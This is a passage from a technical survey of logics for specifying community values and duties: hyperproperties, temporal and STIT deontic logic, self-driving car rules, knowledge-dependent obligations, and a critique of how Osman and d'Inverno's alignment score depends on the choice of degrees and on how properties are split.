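An app whose only possible run is $x$ treats nobody unequally, and neither does an app whose only possible run is $y$. A formula for equal treatment would therefore have to be true of both runs. But an app that can produce both runs discriminates by age, and it would also satisfy the formula, since a system satisfies a formula if all its runs do.

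Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term *hyperproperty* for requirements that apply to a whole set of runs. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, each of which is itself a set of runs. Most of their examples come from computer security, but one is about waiting times. "The average wait in each run is under a second" is an ordinary property, but "the average wait over all runs is under a second" is a hyperproperty, because a slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast.

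Making a system more specific can also unexpectedly violate a hyperproperty. Suppose the app allocates scarce help by lottery, and the community requires that whenever the app refuses a request, it could have granted the same request. Replacing the lottery with a fixed order only removes possible runs, but it breaks this requirement, although removing runs can't break an ordinary property.

Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, extended LTL with quantifiers over runs to create HyperLTL. A security policy that Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, uses as an example becomes a rule of equal treatment with a change of atoms. Let $r$ stand for "the request is urgent" and $v$ for "the app has found a volunteer". Then

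$$\forall\pi\,\forall\pi'\;\big((r_\pi \leftrightarrow r_{\pi'}) \rightarrow \Box(v_\pi \leftrightarrow v_{\pi'})\big)$$

means that for any two runs π and π′ that start with equally urgent requests, the app has found a volunteer in one at exactly the moments when it has in the other. The formula does not mention age, so a difference in age cannot excuse a difference in treatment. Runs $x$ and $y$ together violate it. A realistic version would also have to compare the kind of help and the volunteers available, so the designer still has to decide which requests are relevantly alike. Hare's test of universal principles needed a similar comparison.

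The computation required depends on the formula's pattern of quantifiers. Finkbeiner reports that deciding whether a HyperLTL formula has a model is no harder than for LTL if all its quantifiers are of one type. The same question is undecidable in general for formulas like the lottery rule, which requires that for every run there exists another. Checking a formula against a given finite system is always decidable, but each switch between "every" and "exists" can make it exponentially harder. The formula for equal treatment has no switches, so checking it takes comparatively little computation.

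So a program using Osman and d'Inverno's framework cannot calculate a degree of satisfaction for equal treatment from one record of what the app did. It needs a description of everything the app could do, or at least the results of repeated trials in which only the requester's age changes.

### Whether people read the formulas correctly

A community that adopts a temporal formula has to trust that someone understands it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, looked at 25 papers that claimed humans can interpret temporal logic. No paper had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

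They then ran an experiment with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods (the use of logic to specify and check systems). Participants saw the starting position of a simple game of capture the flag, along with a specification in signal temporal logic that the blue team's plan had to satisfy. They had to judge whether every plan that met the specification would win, some plans would meet it but lose, or no plan could meet it. Each participant judged 30 of the 60 cases.

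Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Because participants tended to accept specifications, they were usually right about the valid ones but usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose, where mistakes matter most for safety.

Participants familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right. Translating the symbols into English or drawing them as a decision tree made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the English. The notation is therefore not the only difficulty. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. But the question was about *all* plans, which makes it a question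 of entailment.

People do much better when they only have to judge whether a formula is true of one run. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied LTL in four rounds, with 90 students, 57 students, 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. The last three rounds included 728 judgments about whether a given run satisfied a given formula, and by their counts 82 of these, or 11%, showed a misconception. Translation was harder, especially into LTL:

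| Share of wrong answers | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| From LTL into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| From English into LTL | 47% | 28% | 47% |

When participants wrote formulas, their most common mistake was leaving out an "always". Without its □, norm 3 would apply only to the first hour of the run, and Ben could leak the address in the second hour without owing Ana anything. When participants read formulas, many forgot that "φ until ψ" requires ψ to happen at some point. The formulas were short and described coloured lights or a toy locomotive, and participants had no software to check their answers, so the error rates may not carry over to practical work. But software might not catch a missing □, because the formula is still well formed without it.

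Similar slips appear in published definitions. *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (2025) adds a start time and a deadline to duties in a policy language. In its hospital example, a duty starts when a patient's stay ends and expires exactly 12 hours later. The formal definition connects "the start is undefined" and "the deadline is undefined" with ⊕, which normally means that exactly one of the two is true. On that reading, no duty can have both a start and a deadline, which rules out the hospital example.

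Better tools may help people use temporal logic. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people without training in logic used an interactive program to build temporal queries about how a simulated car behaved. They generally understood the queries and the results, although some ignored the constraints they could place on a run. They could keep experimenting with the program while they answered, and were exploring the car's behaviour, not certifying that every possible plan was safe.

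*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a method that does not require the user to write formulas. Instead, the user labels example runs as acceptable or not. In one example, a robot may pick up a parcel and then deliver it, but may not do both at the same moment. The program finds formulas that fit the labels, looks for a run that satisfies some of them but not others, and asks the user about that run. The user only has to judge whether a single run is acceptable, which Greenman and colleagues found is the judgment people make most reliably. However, the method cannot learn a rule of equal treatment, because the user judges runs one at a time, and run $x$ and run $y$ are each acceptable on their own.

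## Modal logics of agency, knowledge and the promotion of values

"Ben ought to get Ana to hospital" gives Ben a task, while "It ought to be that Ana gets to hospital" doesn't give anyone a task. The languages discussed so far tend to blur this difference. In SDL, $O\,\mathit{Drives}(\mathit{ben},\mathit{ana})$ means that Ben drives Ana in every ideal world, but SDL treats his driving like any other fact about those worlds. English can blur the difference too. In an example from *Session 10* (2019), lecture notes from Ruhr University Bochum, "Albert ought to win the medal" can mean either that Albert deserves it after training so hard or that he had better train hard because the team needs it.

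### Choices in a branching tree

STIT logic, short for "seeing to it that", builds agents and their choices into its models. The models represent time as a tree of moments that branches towards the future, and a *history* is one complete path through the tree. An agent who acts at a moment rules out some histories, so the logic treats each choice as the set of histories it leaves open.

Suppose Ana has to be in hospital by noon, and Ben can drive to her house or stay at home.

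| History | Ben's choice | A car comes for Ana | Ana arrives by noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | drive | yes | yes |
| $h_2$ | drive | yes | no, the car breaks down on the way |
| $h_3$ | stay | no | yes, she catches a bus |
| $h_4$ | stay | no | no |

The formula $[\mathit{ben}]\varphi$, "Ben sees to it that φ", is true in a history when φ is true in every history that his choice leaves open. If Ben drives, he sees to it that a car comes, but not that Ana arrives by noon, even in $h_1$, because his choice also leaves $h_2$ open.

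By this definition, Ben also sees to it that two and two make four, whatever he does. *Automating Agential Reasoning* (2019) gives the usual stricter version, deliberative STIT, which also requires that φ not already be settled at that moment. Ben can then *refrain* from something by deliberately seeing to it that he does not deliberately bring it about.

The logic also assumes that agents choose independently, so every combination of their choices is possible. This affects norm 2, because Ben can see to it that he does not pass on Ana's address, but if Carla has it too, he cannot see to it that nobody passes it on. The logic does not represent why Ben chose as he did, and Olson needed a separate operator for that.

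### The gambler

To add duties, we can give each history a number for how good it is. It ought to be that φ if φ is true in all the best histories. Horty (2001), in *Agency and deontic logic*, argues against the obvious definition of "Ben ought to see to it that φ" as "it ought to be that Ben sees to it that φ".

A gambler can place a bet or keep the money. In the version from Ruhr University Bochum, losing the bet is worth −20 and not betting is worth 5. Let winning be worth 10. In the best history, the gambler sees to it that there is a bet and wins, so by the obvious definition the gambler ought to bet. This holds even if the chance of winning is one in a million, because the definition depends only on what the gambler does in the best history.

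Horty compares whole choices instead:

1. One choice is at least as good as another if each of its histories is at least as good as each of the other's. If other agents are involved, this must hold separately for every combination of their choices.
2. One choice *dominates* another if it is at least as good and the reverse is not true.
3. An agent ought to see to it that φ, written $\odot[\mathit{agent}]\varphi$, if φ is guaranteed by every choice that no other choice dominates.

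Betting leads to 10 or −20 and not betting leads to 5, so neither choice dominates the other, and the gambler has no duty to bet and no duty not to. This conclusion avoids the reckless advice, but it is the same whatever the odds. By expected value, the gambler should bet if the chance of winning is above 5/6, and otherwise should not.

Dominance reasoning can go wrong when the choice affects which case is likely to occur. Suppose a student values slacking and passing at 6, studying and passing at 4, slacking and failing at 2, and studying and failing at 0. Slacking is better whether the student passes or fails. But if studying raises the chance of passing from 10% to 80%, its expected value is 3.2, against 2.4 for slacking. Horty's definition avoids the error because it separates cases only by what other agents choose. Passing is not another agent's choice, so the definition compares all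 the outcomes of studying with all the outcomes of slacking, and neither dominates.

Groups can have duties by the same definition. In another of the Bochum examples, Rick and Morty are planning a party. The result is worth 10 if they invite different guests, 2 if both invite the same one, 1 if only one of them invites anybody, and 0 if neither does. Each of them ought to invite somebody, and together they ought to see to it that both guests get an invitation. If both invite the same guest, each has done his own duty but the group has failed in its duty.

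The numbers may be hard to justify. *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2019) shows that the logic does not need them. It uses models that mark some of each agent's choices as ideal, and proves that exactly the same formulas are valid in these models as in models with numbers. In both, agents can always do everything they ought to do, so Carla's conflicting promises have no model here either.

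### Checking the duties of a self-driving car

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of six rules for self-driving cars from Intel's Mobileye division. The rules are supposed to prevent all accidents if every car follows them. In *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020) translated four of them into Horty's logic, combined with a temporal logic for branching time. Those four cover hitting a car from behind, cutting in recklessly, taking the right of way, and waiting forever for a perfect gap. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas found the other two, on limited visibility and avoidable accidents, too vague to formalise.

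Formalizing the rule "right-of-way is given, not taken" caused an unexpected problem. The natural translation is $\odot[\mathit{car}](\neg p \vee g)$, where $p$ means "the car proceeds" and $g$ means "the others have given way". If the car is skidding and cannot help proceeding, $\neg p$ is impossible, so $\odot[\mathit{car}]g$ follows, which means the car has a duty to make the others give way.

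Shea-Blymyer and Abbas replace the formula with $\odot[\mathit{car}]\Box(\neg g \rightarrow \neg p)$, "the car never proceeds unless the others have given way". But $\neg g \rightarrow \neg p$ is equivalent to $\neg p \vee g$, so the same conclusion follows. The skidding car is exempt because Horty's duties require ability. If the car cannot make the others give way, none of its choices guarantees $\neg p \vee g$, and neither version of the duty applies.

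They also criticise RSS for making a car responsible only for accidents in which it is involved. They interpret this as letting a car refrain from refraining from causing an accident between two others. In deliberative STIT, refraining from refraining is equivalent to doing, so RSS would let the car cause the accident. This argument covers only accidents that the car's choice *guarantees*. If a car's erratic braking only makes a pile-up likely, the car does not see to it that a pile-up happens, so the logic cannot express this more common way of contributing to an accident.

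In the 2020 translation, a car changing lanes has a duty not to wait for a perfect gap. In *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), Shea-Blymyer and Abbas turned this into a permission, so that a cautious car breaks no rule. They also built a program that checks whether a car has a given duty, rather than whether it obeys it. The designer describes the car's controller as a graph of states and puts a weight on each transition. The program uses the weights to find the best and worst outcomes of each available action, discards the dominated actions, and tests whether all the others guarantee what the duty requires.

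They tried it on a published controller for joining and leaving a highway:

- The car had no duty to avoid collisions in any state except the one in which it has given up on entering the highway. Another car could always hit it, so no action of its own guaranteed safety. Avoiding collisions is a duty for the cars as a group.
- They then changed the controller so that a collision required the car to refuse to yield and another car to drive aggressively. With a high weight on yielding, the car had a duty to avoid a collision at the next step.
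- With different weights, refusing to yield became one of the best actions. The car gained a permission to drive aggressively and lost the duty to avoid a collision.
- An ambulance with the original controller had permission to leave the highway early. In the modified version, weights that favoured courteous cruising could remove it.

Designers can therefore use the check to find which duties their weights imply, including unintended ones. For example, if every undominated action happens to save fuel, the weights imply a duty to save fuel.

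The weights also determine which duties follow a violation. In an example from 2020, a car ought to stay behind a slower one, but if it pulls out into the opposite lane, it ought to return to its own. Norm 3 works the same way, because once Ben has leaked Ana's address, only histories with a leak remain. However, a bad choice can also end a duty. Suppose Carla ought to visit a sick relative today or tomorrow, and she rules out today. If ruling it out was one of her undominated choices, she ought to go tomorrow. Otherwise, the duty may lapse, because her choice may have led to a moment at which something else is best.

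The time needed to check one controller grows roughly in proportion to the controller's size, but exponentially with the length of the formula. Deciding whether a formula has any model is harder. *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (2007) shows that this problem is NP-complete for one agent and NEXPTIME-complete for two or more. A program may have to guess a model exponentially larger than the formula, but a formula of length $m$ that has a model has one with at most $2^m$ worlds, according to *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* (2013). These results are for operators about single agents. For group operators, which are needed to express Rick and Morty's joint duty, Andreas Herzig and François Schwarzentruber proved in 2008 that the problem is undecidable with three or more agents.

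### Duties that depend on knowledge

Eric Pacuit, Rohit Parikh and Eva Cogan described a doctor who does not know that a neighbour is ill, and so seems to have no duty to treat the neighbour. But under Horty's definition, the doctor has a duty to treat the neighbour if doing so is better whatever anyone else does.

Epistemic logic adds an operator $K_i\varphi$, "agent $i$ knows that $\varphi$", which is true in a world when $\varphi$ is true in every world that $i$ cannot tell apart from it. *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types* (Broersen and Ramírez Abarca) combines this operator with STIT to separate an objective "ought" from a subjective one, by ranking the actions that an agent can *knowingly* perform. The doctor could then have an objective duty without a subjective one. A community might use the subjective duty to decide whether to blame the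 doctor, and the objective one to decide whom its app should alert. The community would also need a duty to find things out, or members could avoid duties by staying ignorant.

The miners' puzzle is harder. Ten miners are together in shaft A or shaft B, and the rescuers do not know which. Floodwater is coming, and they have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one saves nobody, and blocking neither saves nine.

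The rescuers should clearly block neither. But it seems that they ought to block A if the miners are in A, and B if the miners are in B. Since the miners are in one or the other, the rescuers apparently ought to block a shaft. Horty's definition also implies this. The miners' location is already settled, so they are in the same shaft in every history, and blocking it saves ten instead of nine.

Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, handles the puzzle with Deontic Action Model Logic (DAML), in which agents work out what they would know after each action:

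1. Start with six worlds, one for each combination of a shaft (A or B) and a number of survivors (10, 0 or 9). The rescuer cannot tell any of them apart, and the value of each world is the number of survivors.
2. For each action, keep only the worlds that could result from it. Blocking A leaves "in A, 10 survive" and "in B, 0 survive". Blocking neither leaves the two worlds with nine survivors.
3. Average the values. Blocking either shaft gives $(10+0)/2 = 5$, and blocking neither gives 9.
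4. The agent ought to perform the action with the highest average.

If the rescuer learns that the miners are in A, blocking A leaves only the world with ten survivors, and the duty changes. The argument by cases went wrong because it took "If the miners are in A, block A", which is good advice for a rescuer who knows that the miners are there, and applied it to one who does not.

DAML treats all worlds as equally likely, and Cignarale leaves probabilities to future work. With probabilities, blocking shaft A would become the better choice once the rescuers were more than 90% sure that the miners were in it. Engesser and Ciabattoni's agents assume the worst about anything their beliefs leave open, so they would block neither shaft even at 99%.

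The axioms that Cignarale gives for DAML contain an error. The formula $O_i(\alpha|\varphi)$ means that agent $i$ ought to do α under the condition φ. By definition it is true if φ holds after α and no other action has a higher average. Two of the axioms, with $\mathit{pre}(\alpha)$ for the precondition of α, are

- $O_i(\alpha|\varphi \wedge \psi) \leftrightarrow O_i(\alpha|\varphi) \wedge O_i(\alpha|\psi)$
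- $O_i(\alpha|\neg\varphi) \leftrightarrow \mathit{pre}(\alpha) \wedge \neg O_i(\alpha|\varphi)$

The axiom for ¬ implies that $O_i(\alpha|p)$ and $O_i(\alpha|\neg p)$ are never both true, so $O_i(\alpha|p \wedge \neg p)$ is false by the axiom for ∧. Applying the axiom for ¬ again makes $O_i(\alpha|\neg(p \wedge \neg p))$ true whenever the precondition of α holds. Since $\neg(p \wedge \neg p)$ is a tautology, every action whose precondition holds would be obligatory, including blocking shaft A. Adding the condition that no other action has a higher average to the right-hand side of the axiom for ¬ fixes this. The solution to the puzzle is unaffected because it uses the definition and not the axioms.

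Cignarale also models a duty to share knowledge. Alice has to choose a drug for a patient. The usual drug almost always works, but it is useless for people with a certain allergy. The alternative works for 40% of patients, with or without the allergy. This patient has the allergy, but Alice doesn't know that. Given what she knows, the usual drug averages 50 and the alternative 40, so she ought to give the usual drug, even though it won't work. Her colleague Bethany knows about the allergy. If Bethany tells her, the averages become 0 and 40, and Alice ought to give the alternative.

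DAML implies that Bethany ought to tell Alice, but only on condition that Alice ends up knowing about the allergy. The values alone do not support this duty, because in the model Bethany cannot rule out Alice giving either drug, whether or not Bethany speaks. Both options therefore average $(0+40)/2 = 20$, and without the condition, speaking and staying silent are both obligatory. The values would support the duty only if Bethany predicted what Alice will do, which would make speaking worth 40 and silence worth 0.

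### Actions that promote or demote a value

Modal logic can also represent values without turning them into duties. *Value-based Practical Reasoning* (Luo, Liao and Gabbay, 2022) starts with a graph of states, with actions as the transitions between them. The formula $\Box_\alpha\varphi$ means that φ is true after action α, so $\Box_\alpha\Box_\beta\varphi$ means that doing α and then β achieves φ. Some transitions are labelled as promoting or demoting a value. A program can then check whether a plan reaches its goal and which values it promotes or demotes on the way.

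In their example, a robot is going to a pharmacy to buy medicine. It ranks safety above its own good condition, and its good condition above privacy.

| Route | Promotes | Demotes |
|---|---|---|
| Through the neighbour's garden | – | privacy |
| Normal path, then across the road away from the crosswalk | privacy | safety |
| Normal path, then the crosswalk, then through water | privacy, safety | the robot's good condition |

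Each value a route promotes gives an argument for taking it, and each value it demotes gives an argument against. Arguments for different routes attack each other, and so do arguments for and against the same route. An attack fails if the attacking argument's value ranks below the target's. The robot takes the route that gets its feet wet, because the safety argument for that route defeats both the objection that it demotes the robot's good condition and the privacy argument for jaywalking.

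The robot can choose a route only if it promotes something. A fourth route that was dry, safe and private, but had no labels, would have no argument in its favour. This problem doesn't show up in the example because staying out of the neighbour's garden counts as *promoting* privacy. A duty to respect privacy needs no such label, since the robot fulfils it just by keeping out.

However, promotion can represent acts that go beyond duty, which standard deontic logic (SDL) cannot. A designer can label Carla's weekly drives to the hospital as promoting care and leave her choice of socks unlabeled.

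Luo and colleagues do not define the values, so someone has to supply each label by hand. In an earlier framework, Luo and other colleagues treated a value as a formula about states. An action could then count as promoting a value if it made the formula true. This definition would link the labels to value properties, but it would not count gradual progress. If Ana has asked for help ten times and offered it twice, a third offer still leaves norm 1 false, so the offer would not count as promoting a value. Osman and d'Inverno's degree of satisfaction could measure this improvement.

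A ranking of values is also a poor substitute for the norms about Ana's address. If safety ranks above privacy, Ben can give the address to an ambulance crew without an exception to norm 2. But he can also give it to a stranger who wants to warn her about an icy pavement, even if she has refused, because the ranking ignores how much of each value is at stake. And once he has leaked the address, telling Ana may promote honesty, but the labels don't express that he owes it to her.

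## Whether a value framework can be neutral between logics

A community could write its value properties in any of these logics, and Osman and d'Inverno hold that their framework works with whichever it picks. They do not set out their reasoning in steps, but the argument they need is this:

1. The framework uses a value property only through its degree of satisfaction.
2. Every logic on the list supplies a degree of satisfaction for each property.
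3. Nothing else in the framework depends on the logic.

If all of this is true, the choice of logic makes no difference to the framework.

The argument is most convincing as a point about design. Engineers often divide a program into parts that exchange only a few agreed pieces of data, so that they can replace one part without rewriting the others. Here, one part would take a property and some behaviour and return a number, and another would weigh and average the numbers. A hospital and a neighbourhood app could then share the second part. A community that needed more than propositional logic could switch to a temporal logic without debating again how important each value is. In the longer account of the framework, Osman and d'Inverno make this independence a guiding principle. They also leave open how to model the behaviour, and "assume the degree of satisfaction" to be attainable.

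Later work shows that the averaging part does not need logic. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts Osman and d'Inverno's definition of values, but represents each value as a function that assigns a real number to whatever is being assessed, so nobody has to write a formula.

The claim that only degrees matter has one small exception. The longer account sketches a definition of a *context*, such as "a community that supports older people", as a set of properties that must all be satisfied for the context to hold. A context therefore either holds or doesn't, so if one of its properties is satisfied to degree 0.8, the program needs a cut-off to select which importances to apply. The other two premises have more serious problems.

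### What a formula is true of

Osman and d'Inverno define value properties as properties that a program can verify at different states of the world. This definition suits a propositional or first-order formula about last month's record. But norm 3, with its deadline, is true or false of a single run, and equal treatment is true or false of a set of runs. A duty in STIT logic depends on the choices an agent had at a moment, including those the agent did not take. The expression $sd(e,p)$ looks the same in every case, but the program needs a different description of $e$ for each.

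Even the right description may leave several candidates for the degree. Suppose the app has 100 equally likely runs that all start with equally urgent requests. It finds a volunteer at once in 90 of them and never finds one in the other 10.

- "The app finds a volunteer" is true of 90 runs. By the usual definition, a system satisfies a formula only if all its runs do, so the degree is 0. The share of successful runs is 0.9.
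- "The app treats equally urgent requests equally" compares pairs of runs. The usual definition again gives 0. But the two runs match in $90^2 + 10^2 = 8{,}200$ of the 10,000 ordered pairs, which suggests 0.82.

The logic settles only the zeros. The shares also require probabilities for the runs, which an ordinary temporal model does not contain.

A program also cannot always get the degree for a run by adding up the degrees for its moments. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues argue in *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) that safety methods tend to check actions one at a time and miss small deviations that accumulate. They give every norm a number at each moment, negative if the norm is violated, and penalise the violations over time. This catches many small violations, but the total penalty stays at zero if no single moment contains a violation. If the app asks Carla to drive Ana to hospital every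 week for a year, each request may be acceptable although the whole series is not. To catch that, the description of each moment would have to include how often Carla has already driven.

### A norm in force and a norm obeyed

Deontic logic adds a different difficulty. The formula $F\,\mathit{lie}$, "lying is forbidden", can be true while everybody lies. If a community uses it as a value property, its degree of satisfaction measures which norms are in force, not whether anyone obeys them. Four communities show the difference, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

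| Community | "Lying is forbidden" | "Nobody lies" | "Nobody breaks a rule against lying" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the rule, members lie | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has the rule, members are honest | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Has no rule, members lie | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Has no rule, members are honest | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last column follows Engesser and Ciabattoni, who count a violation only when a norm exists and applies. This is the natural way to measure obedience, but a community whose members lie can get a perfect score if it has no rule against lying. A program that searched for new norms to raise this score might recommend repealing the old ones.

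All three columns can be useful. An auditor comparing rulebooks needs the column on what is forbidden, and a community that cares about honesty itself needs the column on whether anybody lies. The designer cannot use the framework to choose among the columns, since each gives an acceptable number.

Authors also define disobedience in different ways. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) counts an agent as failing to comply with an obligation if the agent's knowledge base does not entail the obligation's content, whether or not the obligation's condition holds. If Ben never leaked Ana's address and sends her no message, he fails to comply with norm 3 by this definition, but he has violated nothing by Engesser and Ciabattoni's. Under the Pinocchio definition, an act that nobody recorded also counts against the agent if it was obligatory, but in the agent's favour if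 it was forbidden.

Some encodings cannot represent degrees of violation. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, like Adedeji and colleagues' program, treats obligations as constraints that every model must satisfy, so no model contains a violation to measure.

### Judging acts as well as outcomes

Osman and d'Inverno use the example "lying is never acceptable" to answer the objection that their properties concern only outcomes, as consequentialist theories of ethics do. They suggest that a sufficiently expressive language can also be used to judge acts.

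Propositional logic can describe an act with an atom such as "Ben lied today", as long as the model records acts as well as their results. A deontic operator is needed only when the property is about the *rule* against lying, and an operator for agency only when it matters whether Ben brought something about or merely let it happen. The longer account fits poorly with the reply in any case, because it calls behaviour aligned with a value if the behaviour's *outcome* respects, upholds or promotes that value.

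A rich language is not sufficient either. Suppose Ben can get Ana a lift and a hot meal by telling a lie, and a community gives equal importance to three properties:

| | Ben tells no lies | Ana gets a lift | Ana gets a meal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben is honest | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Ben lies | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

One of the properties is about the act itself, but the average lets good outcomes offset the lie, so "never acceptable" has become "acceptable if the outcomes are good enough". Writing the property in deontic or STIT logic would not change this. The designer would have to change how the framework combines the degrees, for example by rejecting every option that involves a lie before averaging the rest. Osman and d'Inverno leave the method of combination open, so the framework allows this.

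Batzorig and colleagues define two totals that differ in the same way. Their "conscience score" is a weighted sum of all the degrees, and their "deviation" is a weighted sum of the violations alone. If one norm has degree 3, another has degree −1 and both weights are 1, the conscience score is 2 and the deviation is 1. Only the deviation shows that a norm was violated. But a small violation of an important norm can still add less to the deviation than a large violation of a minor one. Engesser and Ciabattoni call their own weighted count of violations a sort of utilitarian perspective. Either system would need another device to represent a duty that nothing may outweigh.

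### Where the degrees come from

Most of the logics on Osman and d'Inverno's list make formulas true or false, so using them requires converting these to numbers. True can be 1, but false can be either 0 or −1. Osman and d'Inverno assume degrees from 0 to 1 when they work out the range of the alignment score, although their two example functions run from −1 to 1. A community that satisfies one of two equally important properties scores 0.5 if false counts as 0, and 0 if it counts as −1. The choice matters even more for a property that the community opposes, with importance −1, because failing to satisfy it adds nothing to the total if false is 0 and adds 1 if false is −1.

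True and false also hide gradual progress towards a norm. Two families of logics build degrees into the formulas themselves.

*Fuzzy logics* give each formula a truth value from 0 to 1, and there are many rules for combining these values. In *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) compared several fuzzy logics with newer graded logics from machine learning and checked their properties in a proof assistant. The table compares the "and" of three fuzzy logics with the framework's average on two properties.

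| Way of combining | 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.6 and 0.6 | Does raising one of two equal degrees help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel: the smaller value | 0.6 | 0.6 | no |
| Product: $a \times b$ | 0.42 | 0.36 | yes |
| Łukasiewicz: $a + b - 1$, but at least 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | only from 0.5 upwards |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.6 | yes |

The last two fuzzy logics in the table also have a second "and", which takes the smaller value, as Gödel's does. So choosing fuzzy logic, or even Łukasiewicz logic, does not by itself determine a score. Familiar logical truths can also fail. In Gödel's logic, the negation of any value above 0 is 0, so if $p$ has value 0.6, "$p$ or not $p$" also has value 0.6 rather than 1.

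The *robustness* measure of signal temporal logic starts from quantities instead of degrees of truth. For the condition $x > 3$, the robustness is $x - 3$. Negation flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller value, and "always" takes the smallest value over the whole period. The formula is true if the result is positive and false if it is negative. *Logical Signal Processing* (2020) gives a theorem that if a signal has robustness 5, for example, every signal less than 5 away from it also satisfies the formula.

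Norm 1 suits this approach. Subtracting each member's requests from their offers gives Ana −8, Ben 0, Carla 8 and Dev −6. Dev no longer causes a division by zero, and Carla would still keep the norm if the records contained seven mistakes. Osman and d'Inverno's example functions are similar in form, since they measure how far a quantity is from a threshold and then rescale the result.

Ben's robustness of 0 causes a minor problem. In *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020) require a formula to be true exactly when its robustness is at least 0. Negation flips the sign of the robustness, so "Ben keeps norm 1" and "Ben does not keep norm 1" both have robustness 0 and would both be true. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) avoids this contradiction by drawing a conclusion only from values above 0, but then Ben's 0 does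 not settle whether he keeps the norm.

Units are a bigger problem for an alignment score. Suppose Ben tells Ana about a leak 20 hours before the deadline, and Ana's margin on norm 1 is −8 requests. The average of 20 and −8 is 6, which looks good. But Ben's margin is 0.83 if measured in days, and the average is then about −3.6. The designer has to convert both margins to a common scale first, and the conversion sets how many hours are worth one request. Osman and d'Inverno convert them by choosing a maximum for each quantity.

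Norm 2 has no obvious margin, since Ana either consented or did not. *Robust Linear Temporal Logic* (2015) criticises an earlier graded logic for requiring the designer to supply a number between 0 and 1 for every atom. In the logic it proposes, atoms remain true or false, and the degrees come from how their truth values change over time. The designer can then rate Ben higher if he leaks an address once than if he never stops leaking, without inventing a degree of consent.

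Degrees can also be defined for richer languages. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) defines robustness for a first-order logic about signals and proves that it agrees with the ordinary true-or-false reading. But these degrees can be infinite, and a single infinite degree would outweigh every other property in an average.

So designers can add degrees to most logics, but they have to choose which degrees to use, and the choice affects behaviour if a program learns from the score. When "and" takes the smaller value, the community's robustness for norm 1 is Ana's −8. If Dev makes six offers and gets into balance, the robustness stays at −8, so a learning program would get no credit for encouraging Dev. Varnai and Dimarogonas call this the shadowing problem. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026) reports experiments in which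 graded logics that reward such partial progress consistently did better than fuzzy logics, although the different number ranges may explain part of the gap.

### The same values written differently

Suppose every property now has a degree that everyone accepts. The alignment score still depends on how the designer divides the community's values into properties. Let all importances be 1, and let the properties $p$, $q$ and $r$ have degrees 1, 0 and 1. The score is

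$$\frac{1 + 0 + 1}{3} \approx 0.67$$

If the designer writes $p$ and $q$ as the single property $p \wedge q$, that property is false, and the score falls to $(0 + 1)/2 = 0.5$, although the community's values and behaviour are the same.

Adding redundant statements can have the opposite effect. With only $p$ and $q$, the score is 0.5. Adding the tautology $p \vee \neg p$, which is true whatever anyone does, raises it to 0.67. A community is unlikely to add a tautology on purpose, but it can easily adopt a rule that already follows from its other rules.

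Joining properties with "and" can change which option a program prefers. Suppose there are four properties, and plan A satisfies two of the first three while plan B satisfies only the fourth. If the designer writes the properties separately, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.25. If the designer joins the first three with "and", A scores 0 and B scores 0.5.

The choice of logic matters here because it influences where one property stops and the next begins. For a community of 100 members, norm 2 is one formula in first-order logic but 9,900 conditions in propositional logic, and a designer might well enter these as separate properties. Suppose Ben leaks Ana's address, nobody else leaks anything, and everyone keeps norm 1. With norm 2 as one property, the community scores $(0+1)/2 = 0.5$. With 9,900 separate properties, it scores

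$$\frac{9{,}899 + 1}{9{,}901} \approx 0.9999$$

Norm 1 has also become almost irrelevant, since it is now one property among 9,901. The designer can avoid this by joining the other 9,900 conditions into one conjunction, but the framework does not require this.

Sometimes the language forces us to split one duty into several. Suppose Dev has to return the borrowed chairs and clean them. In SDL, this can be one duty, $O(\mathit{return} \wedge \mathit{clean})$, but in Engesser and Ciabattoni's fragment it has to be two. If Dev returns the chairs dirty, he scores 0 for obeying the single duty but an average of 0.5 for the two.

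Splitting a property can also change the importance of the abstract value above it, which Osman and d'Inverno calculate as the average of its children's importances. If fairness has two properties with importances 0.9 and 0.3, its own importance is 0.6. Splitting the more important property into two of 0.9 each raises fairness's importance to 0.7. In the longer account, they also suggest multiplying each property's contribution by the number of paths that lead to it in the graph. Adding a second abstract label above a property, perhaps only to make the graph easier to understand, would then double its contribution to the score.

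### Can the importances make up for it?

A defender of neutrality can reply that these are errors in the weights, and that if the designer merges or splits properties, the community should readjust the weights until the score is correct.

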